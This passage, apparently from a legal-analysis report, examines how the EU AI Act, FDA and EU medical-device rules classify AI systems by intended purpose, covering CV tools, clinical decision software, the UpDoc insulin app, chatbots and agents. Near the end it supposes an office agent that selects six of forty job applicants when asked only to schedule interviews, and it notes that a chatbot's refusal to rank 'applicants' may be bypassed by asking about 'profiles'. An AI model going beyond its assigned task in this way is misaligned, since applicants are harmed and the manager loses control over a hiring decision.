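Version B should be treated as high-risk as the original brochure describes it, because offering "insightful summaries" for finding "the best people" encourages the last two kinds of sentence. The rewritten version, which lists every job, qualification and language and offers no opinion, has a much better case for not being high-risk, since the Commission accepts that purely descriptive analysis of applications may be preparatory.

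A regulator could still object that the rewritten tool leaves out the rest of the CV, such as what the applicant did in each job, and that the visa tool would lose its exemption if it hid documents. The company could reasonably answer that nothing is hidden, because the recruiter has to open the CV before deciding. But this answer depends on recruiters reading the CV, not just opening it.

The draft also leaves unclear whether a factual summary of one person's CV counts as preparatory. General background can be preparatory and a recommendation or evaluation can't, but the summary is neither. Adding an applicant summary to the examples in the final guidelines would resolve this better than arguing from the existing ones.

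It is also unclear on what basis the rewritten version B would avoid the high-risk tier. In one paragraph, the Commission treats descriptive analysis as a listed use that may be exempt, in which case the company would have to register the tool. In the next, it suggests that tools presenting facts without evaluative weight may fall outside the listed use altogether and so need no registration. The cautious course is to claim the exemption for a preparatory task, document it and register, because registration is a small burden and a regulator may question why a CV tool is missing from the database.

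### How reliably people and software classify systems

The best-known attempt to classify a large set of business systems is a study that the German organisation appliedAI published in 2023, though it is now mostly of historical interest. appliedAI classified 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The classification of the remaining 40% was unclear, and employment was one of the difficult areas. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

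The Act was still a proposal at the time, without the filter in its present form or any official examples, so the 40% isn't a reliable figure for the share of systems that are unclear today. Some of those cases would probably be easy to classify now, but others might be harder because the filter adds questions about material influence and profiling. The sample of companies wasn't random either, so the 18% is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

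The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) consists of scenarios describing AI systems, each labelled with the correct risk level. A language model that could look up passages of the Act found 88% of the high-risk systems (a recall of 0.88), and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled (a precision of 0.82). At those rates, for every 100 high-risk systems, it would miss 12 and wrongly label about 19 others as high-risk.

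That is useful for a first pass through a company's systems, but not for a final decision. The 12 missed systems are a more serious problem than the false alarms, since their providers would skip the mandatory testing. In a company where high-risk systems are rarer than in the benchmark, a larger share of the alarms would be false, assuming the software made mistakes on the other systems at the same rate.

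More importantly, the scenarios include the intended use, so the software only has to match it to the law, which is the easier part of the job when the purpose is clear. For version B, most of the difficulty is in working out whether the summaries are meant to evaluate anyone, and a scenario that gives the answer removes that difficulty. A harder test would provide the brochure, the manual and some sample outputs, and have the software work out the purpose. It could also include pairs of statements for the same tool, like the two descriptions of version B, to see whether the verdict changes when it should.

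Neither result shows how reliably a provider would classify its own product. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose web tool was described earlier, watched practitioners do this but did not report how many got it right. Unlike the researchers and the software, a provider also has a financial interest in the answer.

### The case against fixed lists

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a provider following Article 6 never calculates either. In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues objected that the risk categories depend on broad fields of application, which may lead to wrong estimates of the risk's size. They proposed assessing specific scenarios instead. They were writing before the Act was final, and the filter meets their objection only to a limited extent, because the European Commission states that, beyond the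 four conditions, there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk.

Classification by intended purpose can be too strict or too lenient. A CV-ranking tool may have very little effect on anyone at a firm that hires three people a year and reads every CV twice, but it is in the same tier as one that sorts applicants for a national employment agency. An app that tells jobseekers which vacancies suit them is outside the hiring category, even if millions of people follow its advice and it steers women towards lower-paid jobs. The Commission also excludes systems that assess an incorporated company's credit, although the owner could lose their livelihood if a loan is refused.

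The factors missing from the individual assessment appear elsewhere in the Act. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it has to look at how widely systems are used, whether they have already caused harm, how easily people can opt out and whether the outcome is reversible. So the legislators wanted the actual risk to be assessed, but by the Commission for whole categories of use rather than by each provider for its own system.

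There are good reasons to classify systems by a list of intended uses rather than by estimated harm. Classification happens before release, when the provider has little evidence of how much harm its system will do. The provider would also save money by estimating low, and a regulator would find the estimate hard to disprove. It is easier to check whether a system has a listed use, such as ranking applicants. A list also lets customers and competitors predict the classification, and two providers selling the same kind of tool should end up with the same duties.

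How well lists provide that certainty is an open question. The unclear 40% in appliedAI's study suggests that a list alone didn't provide much of it. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with official examples by 2 February 2026, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, but only a draft appeared, in May. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the final Act and the draft examples, which would be the obvious way to test whether the examples help.

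Lists are harder to game than self-assessed risk scores, but the filter brings back some self-assessment. A provider who can't argue that a ranking tool is low-risk can still argue that its summaries are merely preparatory, although the rules on linked components, profiling and registration limit that argument. The list seems defensible as a first way to sort systems, particularly for clear cases like versions A and C. For version B, the dispute mostly shifts from how much harm the tool might do to what its provider meant by a summary.

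## How intended use classifies medical software

Medical regulators have classified products by declared purpose for decades. Like version B, some medical software has been hard for them to classify because a tool that helps with a decision may also influence it.

A company might sell hospitals a program that reads a patient's record and helps doctors choose an antibiotic for pneumonia. One version could list every antibiotic that the treatment guidelines allow for the patient, with reasons for and against each, while another names a single drug. Both could run on the same model, but US law treats them differently, and EU law is stricter than US law even for the version that lists the options.

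### Device or not, and which class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so a company must first determine whether its program is a device. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. A program that only schedules hospital beds isn't a device. To determine the intended use, FDA can consider the product's advertising and how it works, as well as its label.

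If the program is a device, its class determines which controls apply. Class I is for low-risk devices, which mostly need only general controls such as registration, truthful labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, whose makers usually need a 510(k) clearance. To get one, they must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already lawfully on the market. Class III is for high-risk devices, whose makers generally must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can use the De Novo route, in which FDA creates a new classification.

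Intended use matters again at this stage because a device can't be substantially equivalent to a predicate with a different intended use. Companies therefore have a reason to describe a new product as narrowly as an old one. FDA then reviews a product with clear limits, but a new technology may end up in a category that wasn't designed for it.

### The exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes four criteria for clinical decision support, all of which the software must meet to be exempt. Its maker must intend it:

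1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines
3. to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
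4. to enable the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently.

The version that lists antibiotics has a good case for exemption. It would fail the first criterion if it also analyzed the chest X-ray, and the third if patients used it at home.

On 6 January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on these criteria without first asking for public comment. The most important change concerns software that recommends one specific course of action. Since 2022, FDA has held that such software fails the third criterion, which makes the single-drug version a device. That remains its official position, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria.

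FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is very close to the single-drug version, yet doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics for pneumonia. If the program named one of three acceptable drugs because it cost the hospital less, the company could hardly rely on the new policy. It would be safer to name a single drug only when allergies and test results rule out the others, and to show the full list otherwise.

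Even then, the single-drug version remains a device under FDA's reading of the law. The company is relying on FDA's decision not to enforce the rules, which FDA could presumably reverse in another update.

The other changes are less clear:

- **Urgent decisions.** FDA removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but left it in at least one place. It now also considers urgency under the fourth criterion, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the reasons. An antibiotic program for patients with septic shock would therefore still be risky to treat as exempt.
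- **Patterns.** Separate measurements, such as a temperature taken on each ward round, generally don't count as a "pattern" under the first criterion. FDA still doesn't specify how many readings, or how close together, would make one.
- **Explanations.** FDA had recommended that companies explain the software's inputs, logic, data and validation in plain language. A description of the general approach may now be enough.

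Before these changes, critics including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb worried that developers would limit their products to avoid regulation. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) instead warns that, under the revision, many generative AI tools that probably needed FDA approval before could now reach clinics without it.

It isn't certain how many would qualify. STAT's *FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) quotes Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying it is unclear how generative AI fits the framework. At least one of FDA's examples, a tool that drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, does seem to involve generative AI. A tool that read the scan itself would fail the first criterion.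 Treating the two tools differently is defensible, since the drafting tool works from a scan that a radiologist has already interpreted, but it could still turn a cautious finding into a confident diagnosis.

The fourth criterion is probably the hardest for a language model to meet in substance. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any antibiotic, so a doctor who has read the reason hasn't necessarily reviewed what the recommendation was based on. Links to the relevant guideline and the patient's test results would be more useful because the doctor can check them.

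### Wellness products

The Cures Act also exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products, which covers those that promote general health or healthy activities and those that help people reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases through habits whose health benefits are well accepted.

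The FDA used to regard measuring blood pressure as inherently connected to diagnosing disease. According to the National Law Review, the January 2026 changes allow some products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation to count as wellness products. For example, a wristband could report blood pressure alongside pulse and sleep quality to help its wearer judge how well they have recovered from exercise. The sensor must be non-invasive and low-risk, and the company can't show values that look like clinical readings unless it has validated them.

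The same wristband would become a device if the company advertised it for monitoring hypertension. FDA also looks at what the product does, so a wristband that told people to adjust their medication would be a device even if the packaging mentioned only fitness. A carefully worded message that a doctor's evaluation may be helpful is sometimes acceptable without making the wristband a device.

Generative AI is already in use near this line. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that gives users personalised wellness recommendations based on their readings. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom's position was that the feature needed no submission to FDA. That position is much easier to defend for a recommendation to take a walk after lunch than for one to take less insulin.

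### The European route

The EU has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a chatbot can qualify if it gives patient-specific clinical advice.

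In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered software similar to the antibiotic program. The case, *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), arose from a French requirement to certify software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. The Court ruled that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never acts on the patient's body. The ruling applies only to that function, so a hospital package can include a prescribing module that is a device and a billing module that isn't.

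The Court was interpreting the directive that preceded the current regulation, but its reasoning still guides how regulators approach software. A searchable copy of the pneumonia guidelines wouldn't be a device, because it does nothing with an individual patient's data. The version that lists antibiotics matches the guidelines to a particular patient, so it very likely is a device in the EU, though it may be exempt in the US.

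Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most medical device software. Software intended to provide information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software intended to monitor physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger to the patient. All other device software is in class I.

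The step from class I to class IIa has the largest consequences for AI. A notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above, so a diagnostic or treatment tool that uses AI will normally also be high-risk under the AI Act's product route. Khan and Saeed add that the July 2026 amendment lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where the medical rules already provide equivalent protection.

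Some experts consider the European approach too strict for tools that only summarise patient records, the medical counterpart of version B. Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn* reported in 2025 that German and French regulatory specialists wanted the EU to copy the US exemption, with careful monitoring after release. The exemption would make such tools easier to sell, but regulators would have to find out from use in hospitals whether the summaries omit anything important.

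### "Informs" and "drives"

MDCG 2019-11, the guidance on classifying software from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. The group, which brings together national regulators, kept that starting point when it revised the guidance in June 2025 to add clarifications and examples. A table in the guidance, adapted from an international framework, separates software that *informs* clinical management from software that *drives* it. Informing means setting out options or gathering relevant information without triggering an immediate action, while driving means guiding the next test or treatment.

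The list of antibiotics informs the doctor, and the single recommendation drives the treatment. The results would be roughly as follows:

| | Lists the suitable antibiotics | Names one antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| US | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | A device, but FDA won't enforce the rules if no other option is appropriate |
| EU, patient in a serious condition | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| EU, patient in a critical condition | Class IIa | Class IIb |

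In the EU, the distinction between software that informs a decision and software that drives it affects the class only when the patient's condition is critical. Even then, the distinction rests on guidance, because Rule 11 itself uses neither term. A wrong antibiotic can kill a patient in intensive care, so on a literal reading of the rule both versions could belong in class III. The guidance is considerably more lenient, but it isn't binding, and a company that relies on it should explain why the doctor's role makes the most serious harm less likely.

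A more basic objection to the distinction is that a company can choose how it describes a program but has much less control over how doctors respond to the output. Suppose the program lists four antibiotics and doctors nearly always prescribe the one at the top. The list then works like a recommendation, although the company describes it as information. The reverse can happen when doctors distrust a program and ignore its single recommendation. Fatigue, night shifts and a default button next to the first drug could all change the program's influence while its stated intended use stays the same.

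The hospital could measure the list's influence by shuffling the order of equally suitable drugs and checking whether prescriptions follow the order. If they do, the order is affecting treatment. This test would come too late for classification, and the result might differ between hospitals. But a small trial with realistic cases before release would be better evidence of influence than the word "informs" in the manual.

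FDA seems to accept much of this objection. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of FDA's latest thinking, an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personalised or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". This is still a judgement about the output rather than what doctors do with it, but it's much harder to get around by rewording the output.

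### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

That thinking comes from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper FDA published on 18 August 2026. It discusses how the agency should assess the risk of devices that use generative AI, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. FDA says on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy. A company can't cite it as a rule, but it is a useful indication of what FDA may ask about.

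FDA suggests assessing risk along two axes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes them as the clinical significance of the device and its autonomy. More precisely, the significance axis concerns how much harm could result if somebody relied on an incorrect output, and the autonomy axis concerns what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the autonomy axis. Here they are with the antibiotic program added:

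| Position | FDA's kind of example | The antibiotic program |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future heart problem | Lists the suitable drugs |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Names one drug |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | Starting a set of clinical orders under supervision | Prepares the prescription and sends it once a doctor approves |
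| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing medication without supervision | Prescribes the drug itself |

The second axis, harm, can outweigh the first. FDA considers starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke riskier than prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, even with similar supervision. It is also considering placing laboratory diagnostic, measurement and signal-processing functions higher on the harm axis, although they only provide information, because users often can't check the basis for the result.

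In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this comparison, more autonomy means less oversight, so an error is more likely to cause harm. That is reasonable as long as the supervisor catches errors. If doctors approve every prescription the program prepares, the supervised version is hardly safer than the autonomous one, and the same behavioural objection applies.

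Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA also doesn't explain which generative functions are devices, or how positions on the framework's two axes correspond to classes I to III. The company can place its antibiotic list at the low end of the autonomy axis without learning whether it needs FDA's clearance.

FDA's more fundamental concern is that generative AI makes intended use hard to confine. A chatbot performs several tasks and varies its answers, and its behaviour may change when someone updates the underlying model, the prompts or the sources it searches. Crowell & Moring explain that a conversation can start with general information and gradually move towards telling the patient what to do. FDA is therefore considering whether to assess whole conversations, and it doubts that adding "talk to your doctor"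 makes an answer less directive.

Some evidence supports this concern. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of decision support that FDA regulates as a device. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios, although FDA had authorised neither for that use. MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, also raises the concern in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which came out of a workshop on medical products built on language models. One risk the report identifies is that the manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine the model's output, especially without guardrails. A company can limit the intended use in the manual, but it needs technical controls to keep the product within those limits.

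Comments on FDA's paper closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked FDA to refine them and to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are in the best position to evaluate the tools.

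*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA plans to develop a policy, but the agency had apparently not published a draft by early December. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Until then, its policy emerged largely through decisions on individual products.

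### How UpDoc confines a language model

The most informative decision so far is probably FDA's clearance on 23 December 2025 of UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients can talk or type to the app, and it tells them how much insulin to take. UpDoc's intended use is much narrower than that of a general chatbot, which would alarm most doctors if it did the same.

According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is a prescription-only product for adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The patient's healthcare professional enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting doses, the blood glucose targets, and what should happen if the patient's glucose is too high or too low. The software uses this plan to compute the instructions it gives the patient.

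The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service that talks to the patient and a Clinical Service. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin and reports several morning readings above the target. The Conversation Service collects the readings, and the software applies the professional's rule to calculate the new dose. By default, the dose can't change by more than 20% at a time, so it could rise to at most 24 units unless the professional has set a different limit. If the dose calculation really is separate from the conversation, the patient can't persuade the app to allow 30.

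UpDoc handles symptoms just as narrowly. According to the company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, the app records whether symptoms are present but doesn't interpret or diagnose them. If a patient mentions a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A general chatbot would probably discuss possible causes, which would be a different use and much harder to test.

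The narrow description also determined how FDA reviewed the product. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with a keypad. Because both calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, the company could claim the same intended use and present the voice and chat functions as a new way of entering data. FDA put UpDoc in class II as a drug dose calculator, under the regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and professionals could use it safely, but did no clinical testing for the submission.

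That seems reasonable for the dose calculation, which has a close precedent, but the conversation deserves more attention. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, argues that the main risk with this design is the model extracting the wrong facts, not inventing a dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the calculator will apply the doctor's rule correctly to the wrong number. According to FDA's summary, users could perform the critical tasks safely, but the summary gives no error rate for spoken readings.

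FDA also approved a plan for certain later changes, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin. Every change under the plan must preserve what FDA calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The company can therefore make limited changes to how the app communicates with patients, but the plan doesn't allow it to start using a language model to set doses.

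### Whether FDA has cleared a generative AI device

In June 2026, UpDoc announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. But in September, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. MedTech Dive also reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

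FDA's definition may explain this. In a 2024 document, FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's patients can always enter their readings by hand, and the dose comes from fixed rules, so FDA could regard the language model as a convenient interface to a dose calculator and not as integral to the device. The decision summary is consistent with this explanation, since it refers to voice and text interactions but never mentions a language model.

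This is an inference, because FDA doesn't seem to have explained the discrepancy. The agency could have reached the opposite conclusion, since the Conversation Service is a named component of the device and delivers the instructions to the patient. It was also initially unclear which product the June announcement referred to. Innolitics thought it might concern a newer clearance, but the law firm McGuireWoods and *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, connect it to the December 2025 clearance.

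On this reading, the spokesperson and the company can both be right. FDA has cleared a device that, according to its maker, contains a language model, but it hasn't authorised a device whose medical function depends on generative AI. MedTech Dive's broader statement is too strong, because the clearance covers UpDoc as a whole, including the Conversation Service, and the company must meet FDA's quality and change-control requirements for all of it. If the company wanted the language model to choose the insulin dose, it would need a new submission, and d-Nav would be a much less convincing predicate.

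## General-purpose systems, which have no single intended use

UpDoc's maker could confine a language model because it sold the app for one job. A company that sells a general office chatbot leaves its uses open, because customers buy it so that they can decide later what to do with it. The same chatbot may draft a tender, translate a complaint and compare forty CVs for a manager who has no time to read them. Only the CV comparison is a listed use under Annex III, and the vendor may never learn that it happened.

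A rule based on declared purpose works poorly for a general-purpose office product. An accurate statement of its intended purpose would be something like "whatever office work the customer has", which includes hiring and gives an evaluator nothing definite to test. A narrower statement would be easy to test but untrue.

### The model and the system

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from general-purpose systems. A model is the trained component, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. A system is a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on GPT models. Only systems can be high-risk. Model developers have separate duties, which depend partly on how capable the model is.

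Versions A, B and C of the job-application tool run on a general-purpose model, but none of them is a general-purpose system, because the company offers each for one purpose. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small software developers, asks the European Commission to confirm that a clearly limited product will not become high-risk because of what the underlying model could do. The draft guidelines already suggest this, since they consider how the provider presents the system. ACT also wants practical guidance on how small firms should document their products' limits, and the draft has very little.

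### Paragraph 12

The central passage is paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, in which the European Commission sets out two rules for multi-purpose systems.

If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable, and don't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A modern chatbot can obviously compare CVs, for example, so its vendor would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

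Under the second rule, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider promotes the excluded use through its overall presentation, examples or positioning. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the result as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. That seems right, and the presumption goes further than the statutory definition does on its face. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, "as specified" in the provider's materials. The phrase "suitable for any task" could be read as specifying hiring along with every other use, and the draft guidelines read it this way. A court might instead decide that the phrase specifies nothing, because the definition asks for a specific context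 and conditions of use.

The rest of the Act gives some support to both sides. Article 75, on market surveillance, refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, so the legislators evidently thought the high-risk rules could apply to such a system itself. But Article 25 covers a customer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so they also expected some general-purpose systems not to be high-risk. If paragraph 12 were read as making every general-purpose system high-risk, that part of Article 25 would have little effect.

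### A vendor that excludes hiring and advertises it

Suppose the chatbot vendor's terms of service forbid customers to use the product to select job applicants, but the vendor's web page for human resources departments shows a recruiter uploading five CVs and asking which applicant best fits the vacancy.

Under paragraph 12, it doesn't matter that the legal team wrote the terms and the marketing team wrote the page, perhaps without reading each other's work. The page promotes hiring, which the terms exclude, so the exclusion fails and hiring is part of the intended purpose. The filter can't exempt the system because comparing applicants' suitability is profiling, so the vendor will have the full duties of a high-risk provider once those duties apply.

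Small changes to the materials could change the outcome:

| Terms of service | Website and sales material | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention hiring | "One assistant for every task in your business" | High-risk |
| Exclude hiring | Recruiter page shows the chatbot choosing applicants | High-risk |
| Exclude hiring | "One assistant for every task in your business" | Uncertain, since the slogan contradicts the terms without mentioning hiring |
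| Exclude hiring | Describe drafting, translation and research, and repeat the exclusion | Probably not high-risk because of hiring |

The last row deals only with hiring. The vendor would also have to exclude exam marking, credit scoring, assessing asylum applications and the other uses in Annex III. A single clause banning "all high-risk uses under the AI Act" would be shorter but hardly concrete, because most office managers couldn't say what it covers.

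DLA Piper observes that many vendors explicitly mention human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions in their marketing, so the second row is plausible. Under the draft, the vendor can't advertise a use and also disclaim it. It can remove the recruiter page, along with the sample prompts and sales decks that promote the same use. Or it can keep the customers it wants by selling a separate hiring product, with its own declared purpose and the duties that follow.

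### When a usage policy is an exclusion

Many AI companies publish usage policies, which often restrict a sensitive use without ruling it out. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment "without human review". A recruiter who has a chatbot rank applicants and reads the ranking before inviting anyone to interview complies with that rule. The system is still ranking applicants, however, and human review doesn't change its intended purpose. For classification, such a policy therefore looks more like conditional permission than an exclusion.

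BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from the trade body for business software companies, argues that usage policies and contract terms should count for more because providers often use them to communicate a product's limits. It asks for examples of limits that are consistent enough, which is a fair request. But it also proposes that a system shouldn't be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Such a statement is much weaker than a ban on high-risk uses such as hiring, and nearly every chatbot vendor could truthfully make it while selling to recruiters.

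The draft gives examples of adequate limits for elections. The European Commission excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing how people vote, such as a chatbot that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice, or one that provides only neutral information about candidates and procedures. These safeguards limit what the product does. By analogy, a chatbot that declined to rank CVs would have a much better claim to exclude hiring from its intended use than one that ranked them but prohibited hiring uses in its terms.

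The European Partnership for Democracy, a civil society network, welcomes this approach. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), it interprets the draft to mean that a chatbot without such a safeguard can be treated like a dedicated voter advice tool, but complains that the point is buried and that the draft doesn't establish how far it extends. The draft also contains some tension. In the same part, the Commission explains that a system must be directed towards influencing elections, not just incidentally capable of it. A general chatbot without safeguards is, at least on an ordinary reading, only incidentally capable. Paragraph 12 resolves the tension by treating the vendor's failure to set limits as a form of intention, which may be good policy but stretches the meaning of "intention".

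Safeguards can also be too narrow or too broad. A chatbot that refuses to rank "applicants" may still rank "profiles", while a broader refusal could stop a jobseeker from getting help with their own CV. The draft doesn't require a perfect block, and no vendor could provide one. It would help if the final guidelines stated how often a safeguard may fail before it is no longer sufficient, or at least what evidence a vendor should keep.

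### Who fixes the purpose

Some lawyers and software companies think that the user determines a general-purpose system's purpose. DLA Piper begins its discussion of multi-purpose tools with this view. BSA adds that vendors may be unable to control or see what customers do, and that a general-purpose system can't meet the high-risk criteria when it goes on the market. If so, a customer who uses one to shortlist applicants would always be changing its purpose, and would take on the provider's duties.

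This has the advantage of placing responsibility with someone who knows that hiring is taking place. But it fits the text poorly, because the definition refers to the provider's intention, not the user's. It would also mean, oddly, that a customer who did exactly what the vendor's recruiter page showed would be "changing" the product's purpose.

The Commission holds that a provider sets a system's intended purpose through its whole presentation of the system. BSA objects that paragraphs 12 and 90, together with the request in paragraph 11 for a clear description of each use, "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. This overstates the effect, because a vendor can still stay out of the high-risk tier by setting limits and sticking to them, but BSA is right that a product without such limits will rarely stay out. A chatbot that is high-risk for every listed use would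 need evidence that it performs well at marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims, among other things. No vendor is likely to attempt this for a general product, so paragraph 12 would mostly push vendors to write exclusions for high-risk uses.

Critics of exclusions worry that they leave customers with less help in meeting their obligations. Suppose the vendor does everything right, as in the last row of the table, but a small employer still uses the chatbot to shortlist job applicants. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The original provider must normally cooperate with a customer who takes over its role, but under Article 25(2) it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

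That may be fair to an employer who ignored a clear warning, but it does little for the applicants. The vendor can test the model but doesn't know the vacancy. A broad exclusion leaves the duties with the employer, who knows the vacancy but can't examine the model. The employer is the least able to perform those duties and may well not know it has them.

Industry and civil society responses to the consultation differ roughly as expected, but nearly all ask for clearer rules on responsibility. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared too many systems, including general-purpose AI, would be classified as high-risk. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, asked for clearer responsibilities along the value chain. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, pointed out that general-purpose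 models may become high-risk in use even if their provider never intended it. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer who changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

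The most defensible answer is probably that the way a provider presents a system determines its intended purpose, as the draft says, and that an exclusion counts only when the product itself acts on it in some way. A vendor that wants the benefit of excluding hiring can reasonably be expected to do something when a user uploads forty CVs and asks for the best five. This would not catch every employer, but most would at least learn that they were about to change their legal position.

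### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, choosing the steps itself and using tools such as email or databases. A person decides to ask the chatbot for a ranking, but an agent may produce one without anyone deciding to ask for it.

Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "arrange interviews for the warehouse job next Thursday". Forty people have applied, and the manager has six free slots. The agent opens the applications, picks six people and sends the invitations. The manager asked only for interviews to be scheduled, which is one of the Commission's examples of an exempt task, but the agent decided to select applicants in order to complete it.

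The definition of intended purpose doesn't clearly cover a use that the software picks. The provider has to classify the system before release, when this task doesn't exist yet. If the vendor advertised an agent that "handles any office job", paragraph 12 covers the case and the vendor is responsible. If the vendor properly excluded hiring, it is hard to say who changed the purpose, because the manager may not have known that any selection would take place. The use could count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that concept mainly determines what a provider of an already high-risk system must consider, and doesn't by itself put a system in the high-risk tier.

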